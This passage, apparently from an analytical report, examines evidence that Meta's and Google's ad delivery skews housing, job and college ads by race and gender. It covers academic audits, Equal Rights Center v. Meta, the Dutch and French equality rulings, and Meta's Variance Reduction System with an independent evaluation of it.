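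The US Department of Justice tried to rule out interest more directly when it investigated Facebook's housing ads. According to the Equal Rights Center, the department sent 150 ads to people who lived near two towns, one 60% Black and the other 90% white. The users were similar in income, age, sex and location. Facebook steered ads for homes in the mostly white town towards white users, and ads for the mostly Black town towards Black users. The department alleged that further tests showed the difference was not due to users' "specific, expressed interest" in living in either town.

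This evidence is more relevant to the defence than the job audit is, because it deals with interest itself. But it covers only "expressed" interest, and people may have preferences they have never stated, which a model can infer from their behaviour. Meta and the department settled the case in 2022, so no trial tested the evidence.

### Ads for for-profit and public colleges

In their 2024 audit, Imana and colleagues applied the paired design to race and education. They matched three for-profit universities that enrol many Black students with three public universities that enrol few. They paired Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, with Colorado State University, where 7% are. The other pairs were Monroe College (42%) with Arizona State University (7%), and American InterContinental University (29%) with Fort Hays State University (2%).

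The researchers tried to pair schools that were equivalent for an applicant. All six offered part-time degrees online, so distance mattered less, and none was very selective. All had at least 5,000 students and already advertised on Meta's platforms, so Meta had data about them.

Between April 2023 and April 2024, the researchers showed the ads to lists of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters in North Carolina. They inferred race from region, as Ali and colleagues had done, but repeated every test with the regions reversed. Each ad ran for a day with a $50 budget and the objective of bringing people to the school's website. The first set of ads had matching text and a picture of the campus or logo, with no faces.

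In all six tests, the for-profit school's ad reached a higher proportion of Black users than the public school's, and in five of them the difference was significant. The exception was one of the two tests of American InterContinental and Fort Hays State, the pair with the smallest gap in Black enrolment.

The researchers then used pictures from the schools' own advertising. The for-profit schools' ads more often showed Black people, and the public schools' ads more often showed white people, so they chose one typical ad for each school. Finally, they replaced the for-profit schools with DeVry, Grand Canyon and Keiser, three private universities whose marketing or recruitment had attracted legal scrutiny. The Equal Rights Center's complaint gives an example from each stage:

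| Ads | Black share, for-profit or scrutinized school | Black share, public school | Significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral pictures | 54.0% | 46.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Schools' own pictures | 54.6% | 42.4% | 6 of 6 |
| Schools with past legal scrutiny, own pictures | 52.6% | 44.3% | 4 of 6 |

These examples are all significant results selected for the complaint, so they are not averages. The samples were much larger than those on LinkedIn. Each ad reached at least 1,500 people, and at that size a gap of 7.4 points gives a Z of about 4. The researchers required only 1.64 for significance because they were testing for a difference in one direction.

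The schools are partly responsible for the wider gap in the ads that used their own pictures, since Kaplan and colleagues had already found that a Black face in an ad draws a larger Black audience on Facebook. The neutral ads are better evidence about Meta because nothing in their pictures suggested the students' race.

Real interest may still explain some of the skew. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that people may know a school's name or have friends and relatives who went there. Black users probably have more of these connections to a university where 79% of students are Black, even if it is in another state. The researchers tried to limit this effect by avoiding elite schools and drawing people at random from the voter lists, but they couldn't measure how familiar anyone was with each school.

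Real interest would also be a weaker justification for skew in ads for for-profit colleges than in job ads. For-profit colleges spend heavily on advertising and have a history of recruiting Black students, so a high click rate among them may reflect years of persuasion. Students at these colleges also tend to fare worse than students elsewhere, so showing the ads to the people most likely to click could leave those people worse off, even if the model predicted clicks perfectly.

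### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization in Washington, D.C., sued Meta in the city's Superior Court on 11 February 2025 on the basis of the education audit. Meta's Variance Reduction System covers ads for housing, jobs and credit, and according to the complaint, the company had shown no sign of making similar changes for education ads.

The group claimed that Meta denies Black users equal service, in breach of the D.C. Human Rights Act, by steering for-profit college ads towards them and public college ads towards white users. Its second claim used the relevance defence against Meta. Meta tells users that it picks the ads most relevant and valuable to each of them, and the group argued that this deceives consumers if Meta actually picks college ads partly by race.

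Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the group had not adequately alleged either intentional discrimination or an "unjustified disparate impact", the legal term for a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without good reason. It objected that the complaint did not show how many Black users in Washington, if any, had received such ads. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, since the researchers had advertised to voters in North Carolina. Meta also claimed protection under Section 230 because other companies had written the ads.

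Judge Yvonne Williams rejected all these arguments on 24 July 2025. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the group had identified a specific practice, Meta's delivery algorithm, and linked it to a racial difference in who sees certain ads. Section 230 did not protect Meta at this stage because the alleged harm came from the company's own steering, not from the content of the colleges' ads.

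At this stage of the case, the judge had to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims were true and ask only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The judge did not decide whether Meta steers college ads by race, or whether differences in interest could justify it. Brody summarizes the ruling as a finding that Meta's conduct was "archetypal" discrimination, but the judge used that word for the allegation.

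The court gave Meta until 14 August 2025 to answer the complaint. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* entry lists the case as ongoing, and in November 2025 Brody described it as pending. No later ruling appears to have been published. If the case continues, Meta may have to justify its ad delivery with evidence, and its own records would be the best place to look for a real difference in interest.

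## Whether delivery exaggerates existing inequality or repeats it

People can agree that Facebook's predictions skew job ads but disagree about whether they make inequality worse. In *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), the campaign group Global Witness said it was concerned that the algorithm was "not just replicating, but exacerbating" the biases in society. Testing this claim of amplification requires a benchmark for the existing bias.

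### Four benchmarks for one ad

Suppose men make up 90% of the people who see an ad for mechanics. One way to compare this audience with a benchmark is to divide odds:

**Amplification ratio = odds that a viewer is a man ÷ odds that a member of the benchmark group is a man**

An audience that is 90% male has odds of 9 to 1. A ratio above one means that delivery amplifies the benchmark's inequality, and a ratio below one means that delivery is more balanced than the benchmark. With invented figures for the benchmarks, the same ad gives these results:

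| Benchmark | Men's share | Odds | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible audience | 50% | 1 to 1 | 9.0 |
| People who click when the ad goes to a random sample | 80% | 4 to 1 | 2.3 |
| Job applicants | 85% | 5.7 to 1 | 1.6 |
| Present workforce | 95% | 19 to 1 | 0.5 |

Facebook has made things worse by three of these benchmarks and has toned down the inequality by the fourth.

The eligible audience is the usual baseline for skew, but it reveals nothing about inequality in the job. Measured against a balanced audience, any skew at all counts as amplification. Global Witness made a comparison of this kind when it looked at one of Facebook's own recruitment ads in 2019. Only 3% of the people who had seen the ad were 55 or older, although nearly 20% of Facebook's British users were. (Facebook may have chosen younger people through targeting, in which case delivery was not to blame.)

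Workforce figures are the easiest to find, but they include people who got their jobs decades ago. A trade that has recently begun to attract women will have a more even mix of men and women among its applicants than among its workers. Applicants are a better guide to present interest, though who applies depends partly on who saw earlier ads. Delivery can also reverse the imbalance among applicants, as it did for the Muslim Public Affairs Council's internship.

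Showing an ad to a random sample of users and recording who clicks comes closest to measuring what the platform is trying to predict. If the ad's actual audience is more skewed than the people who clicked in that sample, the extra skew must come from wrong predictions, from prices, or from the auction itself, which can widen a gap even when predictions are accurate. But only the platform can show an ad to a truly random sample of its users, and no platform appears to have published the results of such a test for job ads.

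An ad can reach a more balanced audience than the existing workforce and still make the workforce less balanced. Suppose an ad for mechanics reaches 900 men and 100 women, and 4% of the men and 1% of the women apply. The employer gets applications from 36 men and one woman, so 97% of its applicants are men, compared with 95% of existing mechanics. But if the platform has shown the ad to the women most interested in the job, they may apply at the same rate as the men, and about 90% of applicants will be men. A researcher can't tell which is happening from the makeup of the audience alone.

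### Global Witness's tests in six countries

In its first test, in the United Kingdom in 2021, Global Witness placed ads for four real jobs and let Facebook decide who would see them. Men made up 96% of viewers of the mechanic ad and 75% of viewers of the pilot ad. Women made up 95% of viewers of the nursery nurse ad and 77% of viewers of the psychologist ad. At that point the group said only that Facebook appeared to be "replicating" existing biases.

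The 2023 tests added France, the Netherlands, Ireland, India and South Africa. Global Witness targeted adults who lived in or had recently been in each country, and asked Facebook to find people likely to click through to the vacancy. Parker Waichman, an American law firm, says the French and Dutch ads had two-day runs between February and April. Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch organization accuses Facebook of gender discrimination in job vacancy ads* (2023) reports that the Dutch test used nine gender-neutral ads linked to real vacancies on the job site Indeed.

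Ekklesia, a British news and comment site, reports that across all six countries, men made up an average of 90.9% of the audience for mechanic ads, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for preschool teacher ads. In the Netherlands, the audience was 97% women for the receptionist ad, 79% men for the chef ad and 96% men for the mechanic ad. In France, only 12% of the people who saw the psychologist ad were men.

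Some results do not fit the pattern. Women made up just 39% of the Indian audience for the psychologist ad, according to a CNN report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In South Africa, women made up 45% of the audience for the pilot ad, although they are a small minority of pilots everywhere.

The Indian result may not be an exception. Men outnumber women among Facebook's users in India by about three to one, so an ad with a 39% female audience probably reached more women than their share of the eligible audience would suggest. India probably also pulled down the six-country average for preschool teachers. An average across countries with such different users is hard to interpret, and Global Witness offered its full results for four of the six countries only on request.

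These tests are good evidence of skew, because Global Witness did not target either sex and the mechanic and preschool ads skewed in opposite directions, which competition for women's attention can hardly explain. The tests are much weaker evidence that delivery makes inequality worse, because most mechanics are men and most preschool teachers are women. The Dutch complaint was more careful on this point, arguing that delivery perpetuates inequality in the labour market and "possibly even increases" it, according to a summary by Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm.

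### AlgorithmWatch's tests in 2020

AlgorithmWatch, a German organization, had already found similar results in Europe. For *Automated discrimination*, journalists advertised six kinds of job on Facebook and Google in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland: machine learning developer, truck driver, hairdresser, child care worker, legal counsel and nurse. They targeted the ads only by geographical area and used the masculine form of every job title.

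In Germany, 4,864 men and 386 women saw the truck driver ad on Facebook. The child care ad ran at the same time and reached 6,456 women and 258 men. The truck driver ad's audience was 93% male and the child care ad's was 96% female, even though both ads used masculine job titles.

The journalists then varied the truck driver ad in France. They tried a feminine job title and one that covered both sexes, and replaced the picture of the truck with one of a country road or cosmetics. The picture had the most influence on who saw the ad, as in the American tests of 2019.

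Google's audiences were less skewed. The gender split never differed by more than 20 percentage points between ads, and it followed no consistent pattern. In Germany the truck driver ad had the highest share of women, the opposite of what would happen if delivery mirrored the workforce. The results from the two platforms are not directly comparable, because AlgorithmWatch had to set a maximum price per click on Google, while Facebook chose its own bids within the budget. Facebook also suspended all the Spanish ads after a few hours as a supposed "get rich quick scheme", and suspended two of the Polish ads as political.

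### Comparing delivery with the workforce

The table below compares Facebook audiences from these tests, and from the 2019 US job ads, with the workforce in the same country at about the same time. Small differences mean little because the workforce shares, which are based on national labour statistics, are approximate and official categories rarely match an ad exactly. US figures, for example, cover all cashiers, not just those in supermarkets.

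| Ad | Facebook audience | Workforce (approximate) | Delivery compared with workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK 2021, mechanic | 96% men | 98% men | Similar |
| UK 2021, nursery nurse | 95% women | 97% women | Similar |
| UK 2021, psychologist | 77% women | 80% women | Similar |
| UK 2021, pilot | 75% men | Over 90% men | More balanced |
| Germany 2020, truck driver | 93% men | 98% men | Slightly more balanced |
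| Germany 2020, child care worker | 96% women | Over 90% women | Similar |
| US 2019, lumber worker | 90% men | Over 90% men | Similar |
| US 2019, supermarket cashier | 85% women | 70% women | More skewed |
| US 2019, janitor | Over 65% women | A little over a third women | Reversed |

Most of these audiences look like the existing workforce or are somewhat more balanced, so by this benchmark the evidence fits "replicating" inequality better than "exacerbating" it. The choice of jobs partly explains this result. An ad's audience can hardly be more skewed than a workforce that is already 98% male, so tests of the most segregated occupations are a poor way to look for amplification. Jobs with a moderate imbalance would be more informative.

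Cashiers are one such job, and the ad's audience was more heavily female than the workforce. Part of the gap could come from Facebook's user base, since women made up about 54% of its US users but only 47% of US workers. After correcting for this difference, the odds that a viewer was female were still nearly twice as high as expected from the workforce. The Dutch receptionist ad may be a similar case, because women do most reception work in the Netherlands but probably not 97% of it. However, the cashier result was among the most extreme of the 2019 results, so it is not representative of job ads in general.

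The janitor ads are the hardest to explain as simple copying, since most American janitors are men. The voter lists may have contained more active female users than male ones, which would have raised the share of women for every ad, but this probably doesn't explain the whole result. If a neutral ad would have reached a 58% female audience, a model that reproduced the imbalance among janitors would have lowered that share to about 47%, well below the actual share.

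Facebook's software may have grouped janitors with other cleaning jobs. In the United States, women hold nearly nine in ten jobs as maids and housekeeping cleaners, and somewhat more than half of the jobs in the two occupations combined. The software might also have linked a picture of cleaning with ads for household products. Nobody has tested either explanation. The mismatch is evidence against the idea that Facebook reproduces employment statistics, but critics mostly argue that it learns from clicks, and women may well click on ads for cleaning jobs more than men do.

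Race is even more sensitive to the baseline. The janitor ads had an audience that was over 75% Black, while about a sixth of American janitors are Black. This looks like enormous amplification until one remembers that about half the people on the uploaded voter lists were Black, compared with 12% of US workers. The fairer comparison is between two tilts. Among janitors, the odds of being Black are about one and a half times those among all workers. How much the ads tilted delivery depends on what a neutral ad would have done:

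- The general list of best albums reached an audience that was 55% Black. Against that baseline, the janitor ads raised the odds of a Black viewer about 2.5 times, more than the workforce would predict.
- The generic Google ad in the housing test reached an audience that was about 73% Black. Against that baseline, the janitor ads raised the odds only 1.1 times, less than the workforce would predict.

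The album ad is probably the better baseline because it used the same voter lists as the job ads, but it ran in a separate experiment. This finding of amplification therefore depends on a baseline that the researchers did not measure when the job ads ran.

In the education audit by Imana and colleagues, Meta's delivery of college ads skewed in the same direction as past enrolment, but by much less. In the example with neutral pictures, the Black shares of the two audiences differed by 7.4 percentage points, while the Black shares of enrolment at the paired schools differed by 27 to 72 points.

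### Whether skew grows over time

Each of these comparisons covers a single point in time. If ad delivery systems are trained on their own past results, the gap could widen from year to year, which would be a more worrying kind of amplification. No published study appears to have measured this by running the same job ads on the same platform over several years.

The nearest evidence covers a much shorter period. Piotr Sapiezynski, who had worked on the 2019 US experiments, told AlgorithmWatch that the gender split of an ad's audience changed little while the ad ran. He called the mechanism "inherently conservative" because it predicts that the past will repeat, and added that "it also creates the future". His observation supports the claim about repeating the past better than the claim about creating the future. A gender split that is stable for a day could still be part of a gap that grows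 over a decade or slowly closes.

The separate tests can't be used to track change over time either, because they took place in different countries, with different pictures and jobs. In 2022, Kaplan and colleagues tested the same kinds of job as the 2019 experiment, but changed too much else for a comparison over time. Global Witness tested British job ads in 2021 and 2023. Those tests could be a start if the ads were the same, but two tests aren't enough to distinguish a learning loop from a change in who uses Facebook.

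Simple arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that skew grows without limit. If each round of retraining raised the odds of a male viewer by a fifth, an audience that was 60% male would be 90% male after ten rounds. Facebook had been selling ads for many years by 2021, yet the audience for the British ad for pilots was still a quarter female, a far higher share than among pilots themselves. New clicks from women, or something else, may be limiting the feedback. The gap may also have started smaller and been growing slowly.

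A proper test would run the same ads every year and show some of them to randomly chosen users. Those users' responses would show whether men's and women's interest had changed. If interest stayed the same while the audience the platform chose for the other ads became more skewed, a feedback loop would be a plausible cause, although the researchers would still have to rule out changes in prices and in the platform's models.

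### The Dutch and French decisions

Citing the 2023 results, Global Witness and women's organizations asked equality bodies in the Netherlands and France to investigate discrimination, and asked data protection authorities there to examine how Meta used personal data. Both equality bodies decided against Meta in 2025.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 in a case brought by Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organization. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute treated displaying job ads as a service under Dutch equal treatment law. That made Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs the company's European advertising, responsible for delivering the ads without discrimination.

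Under European equality law, the complainants had to present facts that suggested discrimination, and Meta then had to show that it had not discriminated. The Institute accepted that Global Witness's tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a disadvantage. It found that Meta had failed to rebut that presumption.

This arrangement matters because a female truck driver looking for work might be unable to prove that Facebook had not shown her an opening, as AlgorithmWatch warned in 2020. In the Dutch case, organizations supplied test results instead of an individual's experience, and the lack of information about Meta's system counted against Meta, the only party that could have supplied it.

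MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that Meta acknowledged to the Institute that gender data can be part of the algorithm, but did not refute the argument that this could promote stereotyping. If the European system does use gender directly, it does not have to rely on proxies for it. Meta's acknowledgment does not show how much weight gender carries in the prediction for a job ad.

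The Institute also said that because the algorithm learns from what users click on, it can build up biased profiles and reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. This is close to the critics' argument, but the Institute described a possibility and did not trace the skew in Global Witness's ads to past clicks. It did not have to, because once the presumption stood, Meta had to show that its practice was lawful and that it had taken enough care. The Institute held that Meta had a duty to investigate stereotyping in its algorithm and take steps to neutralize it, and had not shown that it did so.

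Matching the workforce would have been a poor defence because the legal question is whether the service treats its male and female users differently. The eligible-audience benchmark is the closest to that comparison. A woman who wants to become a mechanic loses the same opportunity whether Facebook exaggerates the trade's gender imbalance or copies it exactly.

Meta declined to comment on the ruling, according to *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* in HRD, a trade magazine for personnel managers. Meta had said in 2023 that it did not let advertisers target job ads by gender, but that does not address a complaint about delivery. The Institute's opinions carry weight with courts, but it cannot compel a company to follow them. HRD therefore overstates the ruling's force when it reports that the Institute "ordered" Meta to change the algorithm, as does KVIA, a Texas television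 station, when it reports that Facebook "must revise" it.

On 10 October 2025, France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that handles discrimination complaints, found that Facebook's system for job ads "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and that this amounts to indirect discrimination, as translated in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* names the complainants as Global Witness and two women's organizations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. Because the finding concerns how Facebook treats its users, it could hold whether the cause was learned bias, prices or a real difference in interest.

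Meta rejected the French decision on 4 November, Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The Défenseur des droits can make recommendations and publicize a company's failure to follow them, but it cannot fine Meta or rewrite its software. After the Dutch ruling, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann said they were considering further steps and were willing to work with Meta on a fairer system. As of December 2026, no court appears to have enforced either decision, and Meta does not seem to have announced a change to how it delivers job ads in either country.

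## What correcting delivery reveals about bias and revenue

The Dutch and French bodies could not force Meta to change its ad delivery, but in the United States Meta agreed to change it for housing ads under court supervision. The American case therefore tests the argument that pursuing revenue causes skew. If ranking ads by total value produces the skew, changing the ranking should reduce it. And if the ranking was using advertisers' money well, changing it should cost someone money.

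### The case that led to the correction

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022, after the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had investigated the company's housing ads and charged it with discrimination. The complaint alleged that Meta had encouraged advertisers to target audiences by race, sex and other traits that the Fair Housing Act protects, that its tool for finding similar users took such traits into account, and that its delivery algorithms relied partly on them to decide who saw a housing ad.

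The two sides announced a settlement the same day, and the court approved it six days later. Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Act allowed, and agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads. More importantly, Meta had until December 2022 to build a system that would make the people who saw a housing ad more similar in sex and race to its eligible audience. If the department judged the system inadequate, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would resume. Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), and the department accepted it.

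### How Meta measures the gap

For each group, Meta compares two shares. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of the housing ad itself. The settlement calls the gap between them "variance" and defines it as half the sum of the differences across groups:

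**Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|**

Suppose the eligible ratios are 50% for men and 50% for women, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. Moving 10% of all impressions from women to men would bring the variance to zero.

The eligible ratio is based on impressions, so heavy users count for more than light ones. If an eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women, but each woman sees 60 ads a month and each man sees 40, the eligible ratio is 60% women. An ad shown equally often to men and women would then have a variance of 10%.

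Users state their own gender, but Meta has to estimate their race from surname, ZIP code and census statistics. It sorts people into four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other), and errors in the estimates make the racial figures less certain. As Timmaraju and colleagues explain, the system also counts impressions in batches and adds random noise to each group's total to stop anyone from working out an individual's race or gender.

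In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on how many housing ads had to stay within a given variance, with targets that rose in stages until the end of that year. Imana and colleagues list them in their 2025 evaluation of the system:

| Limit on variance | Share of ads with 300 or more impressions | Share of ads with 1,000 or more impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, at most 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
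| Gender, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

These targets allow some skew. If the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, an ad meets the 10% limit when men receive 60% of its impressions. But the targets would prevent most housing ads from being delivered as unevenly as the 2019 lumber ads, since an audience that is 90% male has a variance of about 40% against the same baseline. For race, almost a fifth of the larger ads can exceed the 10% limit by any amount.

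### How the system changes bids

VRS changes the amount Meta bids on an advertiser's behalf. Just before a housing ad enters an auction, a model called a controller receives two inputs. One indicates which groups have so far seen too much of the ad and which too little. The other is an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the behaviour of the person about to see an ad. Meta uses people's clicks to train the model that produces the embedding, and leaves out any feature that states gender or race or is derived directly from them.

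Meta trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. In simulated auctions, the controller gained a point for each impression that went to an underserved group and lost one for each that went to an overserved group. It received only a noisy total for each batch, so it also had to learn which of its choices had earned the points.

The system uses one controller for gender and another for race, and it raises a bid only if both signal an increase. If women have seen too little of an ad but Black users have seen too much, the controllers should give conflicting signals for a Black woman, and the bid to show her the ad stays the same. This makes it harder to correct both kinds of skew at once.

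A positive vote multiplies the bid by a fixed amount:

**Total value = advertiser bid × VRS multiplier + ad quality score**

(Here, as in Meta's own shorter formula, the advertiser bid already includes the predicted chance of a click.)

In the invented auction at the start, showing a job ad to a certain woman was worth 8 cents plus a quality score of 1 cent, and the ad lost to a rival worth 10 cents. A multiplier of 1.2 would raise its total value to 8 × 1.2 + 1 = 10.6 cents, so she would see it. Based on past auctions, Meta chose a multiplier large enough to put a housing ad in first place about 40% of the time. It also tested a version that lowers the bid whenever the controllers do not agree to raise it, by enough to put the ad in last place about 85% of the time.

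### Meta's own tests

Timmaraju and colleagues tested both versions for two weeks on live housing ads. The version that could only raise bids reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for gender and 30% for race. The version that could also lower bids reduced it by 76% for gender and 54% for race. Both reduced it more in simulation, where the second version cut it by 92% for gender and 68% for race.

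These are proportional reductions, and Meta did not publish the starting levels. A 76% reduction could mean that the share of ads over the limit fell from 40% to just under 10%, or from 10% to about 2%. The test by Timmaraju and colleagues supports the claim that the system reduces skew, but they give no figures for clicks, advertisers' costs or Meta's revenue, so the test does not show how the reduction affects them.

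The live test does support the critics on another point, by providing evidence from inside Meta's delivery system that ordinary click data contain stand-ins for gender and race. The controller does not receive anyone's gender or race. To steer impressions towards women, it has to identify which people are probably women from an embedding that Meta built from clicks without using gender. Earlier evidence of such stand-ins came from a separate tool for building audiences. The models that predict clicks may make little use of these stand-ins, but the information is available to them.

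### An outside test of the system

Imana and colleagues carried out the first independent test of VRS on real ads, running each ad with and without it. They switched VRS on by declaring an ad as a housing ad. The ads were actually for other things, such as a hair product and golf, because Meta can reject undeclared housing ads. They ran six ads on three audiences each and measured race and gender separately, which gave 36 pairs. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

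Without VRS, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With VRS on, it fell below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. Gender variance was smaller to begin with, and VRS reduced it further in some comparisons.

VRS does seem to have moved delivery towards the eligible audience. The researchers estimated the eligible ratios from the average delivery of the ads with VRS on, so those ads would naturally lie close to the estimate. However, a separate check supports it. The researchers asked Meta how many people on their lists it had matched to accounts, and 43% of the matched users were Black and 55% were women. The average delivery with VRS on was 42% Black and 55% women.

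It seems to have done much less for job ads. Meta voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads in 2023, but it has no legally binding target for them. To compare the categories, Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad on three audiences under each label:

| How the researchers declared the ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| Not declared, so VRS was off | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
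| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance for the employment and credit versions stayed above 10%. A single ad is weak evidence, and Meta may have improved the system since. But Meta applied what it described as the same system to the same ad, and technical difficulty can't easily explain why the large correction appeared only where a court could enforce it.

### Fewer people for the same money

On average, ads with VRS on reached 9.8% fewer people, and the cost of reaching 1,000 different people in a group rose by 12%. These figures largely describe the same effect, because reaching 9.8% fewer people on the same budget raises the cost per person by about 11%.

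The two copies of an ad ran on separate lists of people so that they would not bid against each other, but rival advertisers could have bid differently on the two lists. Rival bids are unlikely to account for the average, because the researchers drew the lists at random and repeated every test three times, and most of the pairs moved in the same direction. The possibility that declaring an ad as housing changes something else about its delivery is harder to rule out. Outsiders can turn VRS on or off only through that label, so any other effect of the label would look like an effect of VRS.

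A system can also make delivery more equal by levelling down, which means showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group and no more in the other. Imana and colleagues looked for this in the six comparisons that used the hair product ad, which ordinarily skews towards Black users and women. In four of them, the ad reached fewer people in both groups when VRS was on. In a fifth, it reached many fewer people in one group without a matching increase in the other.

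If a housing ad follows the same pattern, people in the underserved group are no more likely to hear about the home than before, even though the ad now looks fair by the settlement's measure. The version of VRS that lowers bids may make this outcome more likely because it cuts the bid whenever the gender and race controllers give conflicting outputs for a person, even if that person belongs to a group that has seen too little of the ad.

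Imana and colleagues also found two ways Meta could meet the targets while doing little good, but they did not find that Meta has used either.

Because the settlement counts impressions, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have zero variance against a balanced baseline. The measured fall in reach doesn't show that VRS repeats ads this way, since higher prices would also reduce reach.

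The targets also give a small ad the same weight as a huge one. Meta publishes spending and impressions for political ads, so the researchers used 32,867 of them to estimate the possible effect. If Meta left the largest 19% of ads uncorrected, as the racial target would allow, 79% of all impressions would go uncorrected, compared with about 19% if the exempt ads were chosen at random. The researchers recommend basing the measure on reach instead of impressions and setting separate targets for ads of different sizes, which would close this gap.

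### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler correction. They ran four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, instead of one $20 campaign with VRS on. This meant the budget could no longer shift to whichever group was cheapest to reach or most likely to click.

In the vast majority of the 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Much of the cost of VRS therefore seems to come from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself. One possible weakness is that VRS raises every bid it adjusts by the same multiplier, even when a smaller increase would have won the auction.

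Splitting the money equally does not guarantee an equal split of the impressions, so the cheaper method may also be less exact. The researchers compared it with VRS rather than ordinary delivery, so their results don't show whether splitting a budget costs more than making no correction.

Most housing and job advertisers could not use the method themselves, because Meta bars them from targeting by sex and they rarely know anyone's race. Imana and colleagues suggest Meta could split the budget for them, using the race estimates it already uses for VRS. Meta already has tools that divide an advertiser's budget automatically, so this would probably require little new engineering.

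### A state agency's attempt on Google

Corpus and Koenecke tested budget splitting against ordinary delivery on Google with a state agency that advertises help for small businesses. The agency wanted its ads to reach men and women equally. The original campaigns ran from April to November 2024, and the split campaigns for six weeks in early 2025.

The method is harder to apply on Google, which labels some users' gender as "unknown". These users may be more likely to be poor or non-binary, so a public agency has good reason not to exclude them, but Google does not let advertisers target them on their own. The agency therefore alternated between two pairs of campaigns. One pair had a campaign for women and another for men and unknown users, and the other had a campaign for men and another for women and unknown users. This way, unknown users could always see the ads, and the agency's campaigns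 never competed for the same people.

The table shows men's share among users whose gender Google had inferred, for the agency's click and conversion campaigns.

| | Original campaign, open to everyone | One gender plus unknown users | One gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click campaign, spending | 56.3% | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Click campaign, impressions | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Conversion campaign, impressions | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

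In the click campaign, targeting one gender at a time let the agency control its spending almost perfectly. It had less control over who saw the ads, because women cost more to reach. At those prices, the agency would have had to spend about 52% of its money on women to reach both genders equally. In the conversion campaign, the same method turned a slight skew towards women into a larger one towards men.

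Corpus and Koenecke prefer the version that includes unknown users, which they describe as a middle ground between skew and cost. It was cheaper than single-gender targeting, but in the click campaign it lowered the male share of impressions by only 0.3 percentage points, well within a margin of error that runs from 53.3% to 56.1%. In the original campaign, a drop of that size would have given women about 400 more impressions, compared with more than 4,000 under single-gender targeting. The main argument for this version is that it leaves nobody out, since it does little to correct the skew.

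Both kinds of split cost more per impression than the original campaigns. This result fills the gap left by the Facebook experiment and suggests that splitting a budget adds cost, but less than VRS does. However, the evidence comes from a different platform and time of year, and the split campaigns were new, which can make their early results unstable.

### The reviewer, and the end of court oversight

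The settlement also provided for an outside reviewer to check Meta's compliance. Meta proposed and paid the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse had considerable formal power, since Meta had to give it any information it needed to verify compliance and a court could settle disputes.

According to Imana and colleagues, Meta sent Guidehouse totals every four months. For each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Meta reported the impressions each group in the eligible audience had received, the ad's impressions, and the variance it had calculated. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and checked whether enough ads met the targets. In one report, Guidehouse notes that it did not have disaggregated data and created a synthetic dataset, representing ten days of housing ads, to supplement its analysis.

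A review of this kind can catch errors in the arithmetic, but it can't show whether Meta counted the impressions correctly. Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about costs, so it could not have noticed that advertisers were reaching fewer people for their money. Meta had also added noise to the data, which would have made a suspicious figure hard to challenge. Meta paid Guidehouse, which is an obvious conflict of interest, but the lack of access seems more serious, because a reviewer paid by the government would have faced the same limits.

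The Justice Department's page on the case lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last from October 2024, with an update that December. The page shows no changes after January 2025.

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, but neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced whether it did or whether VRS still runs. Advertisers still had to declare housing, job and financial ads on 9 July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies. But the declaration also triggers limits on targeting, so Meta could keep requiring it after switching VRS off. An outsider could check whether VRS still runs by repeating the paired test, which would cost a few hundred dollars.

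### Who pays for the correction

The experiments support part of the revenue argument. When Meta interfered with its usual ranking, skew fell and advertisers got less for their money, as one would expect if the ranking had been getting them the cheapest results and the skew was a by-product.

But the evidence on cost concerns advertisers, not Meta. In the invented auction, VRS raises the job ad's bid enough to beat a rival worth 10 cents, although the platform predicts that showing the ad to the woman is worth only 8 cents to the employer. Meta can charge the employer for the higher bid, so that the employer pays the difference, or it can charge as though it had never raised the bid and give up the money the rival would have paid. The 12% rise in cost suggests that Meta mostly charged advertisers for the higher bids.

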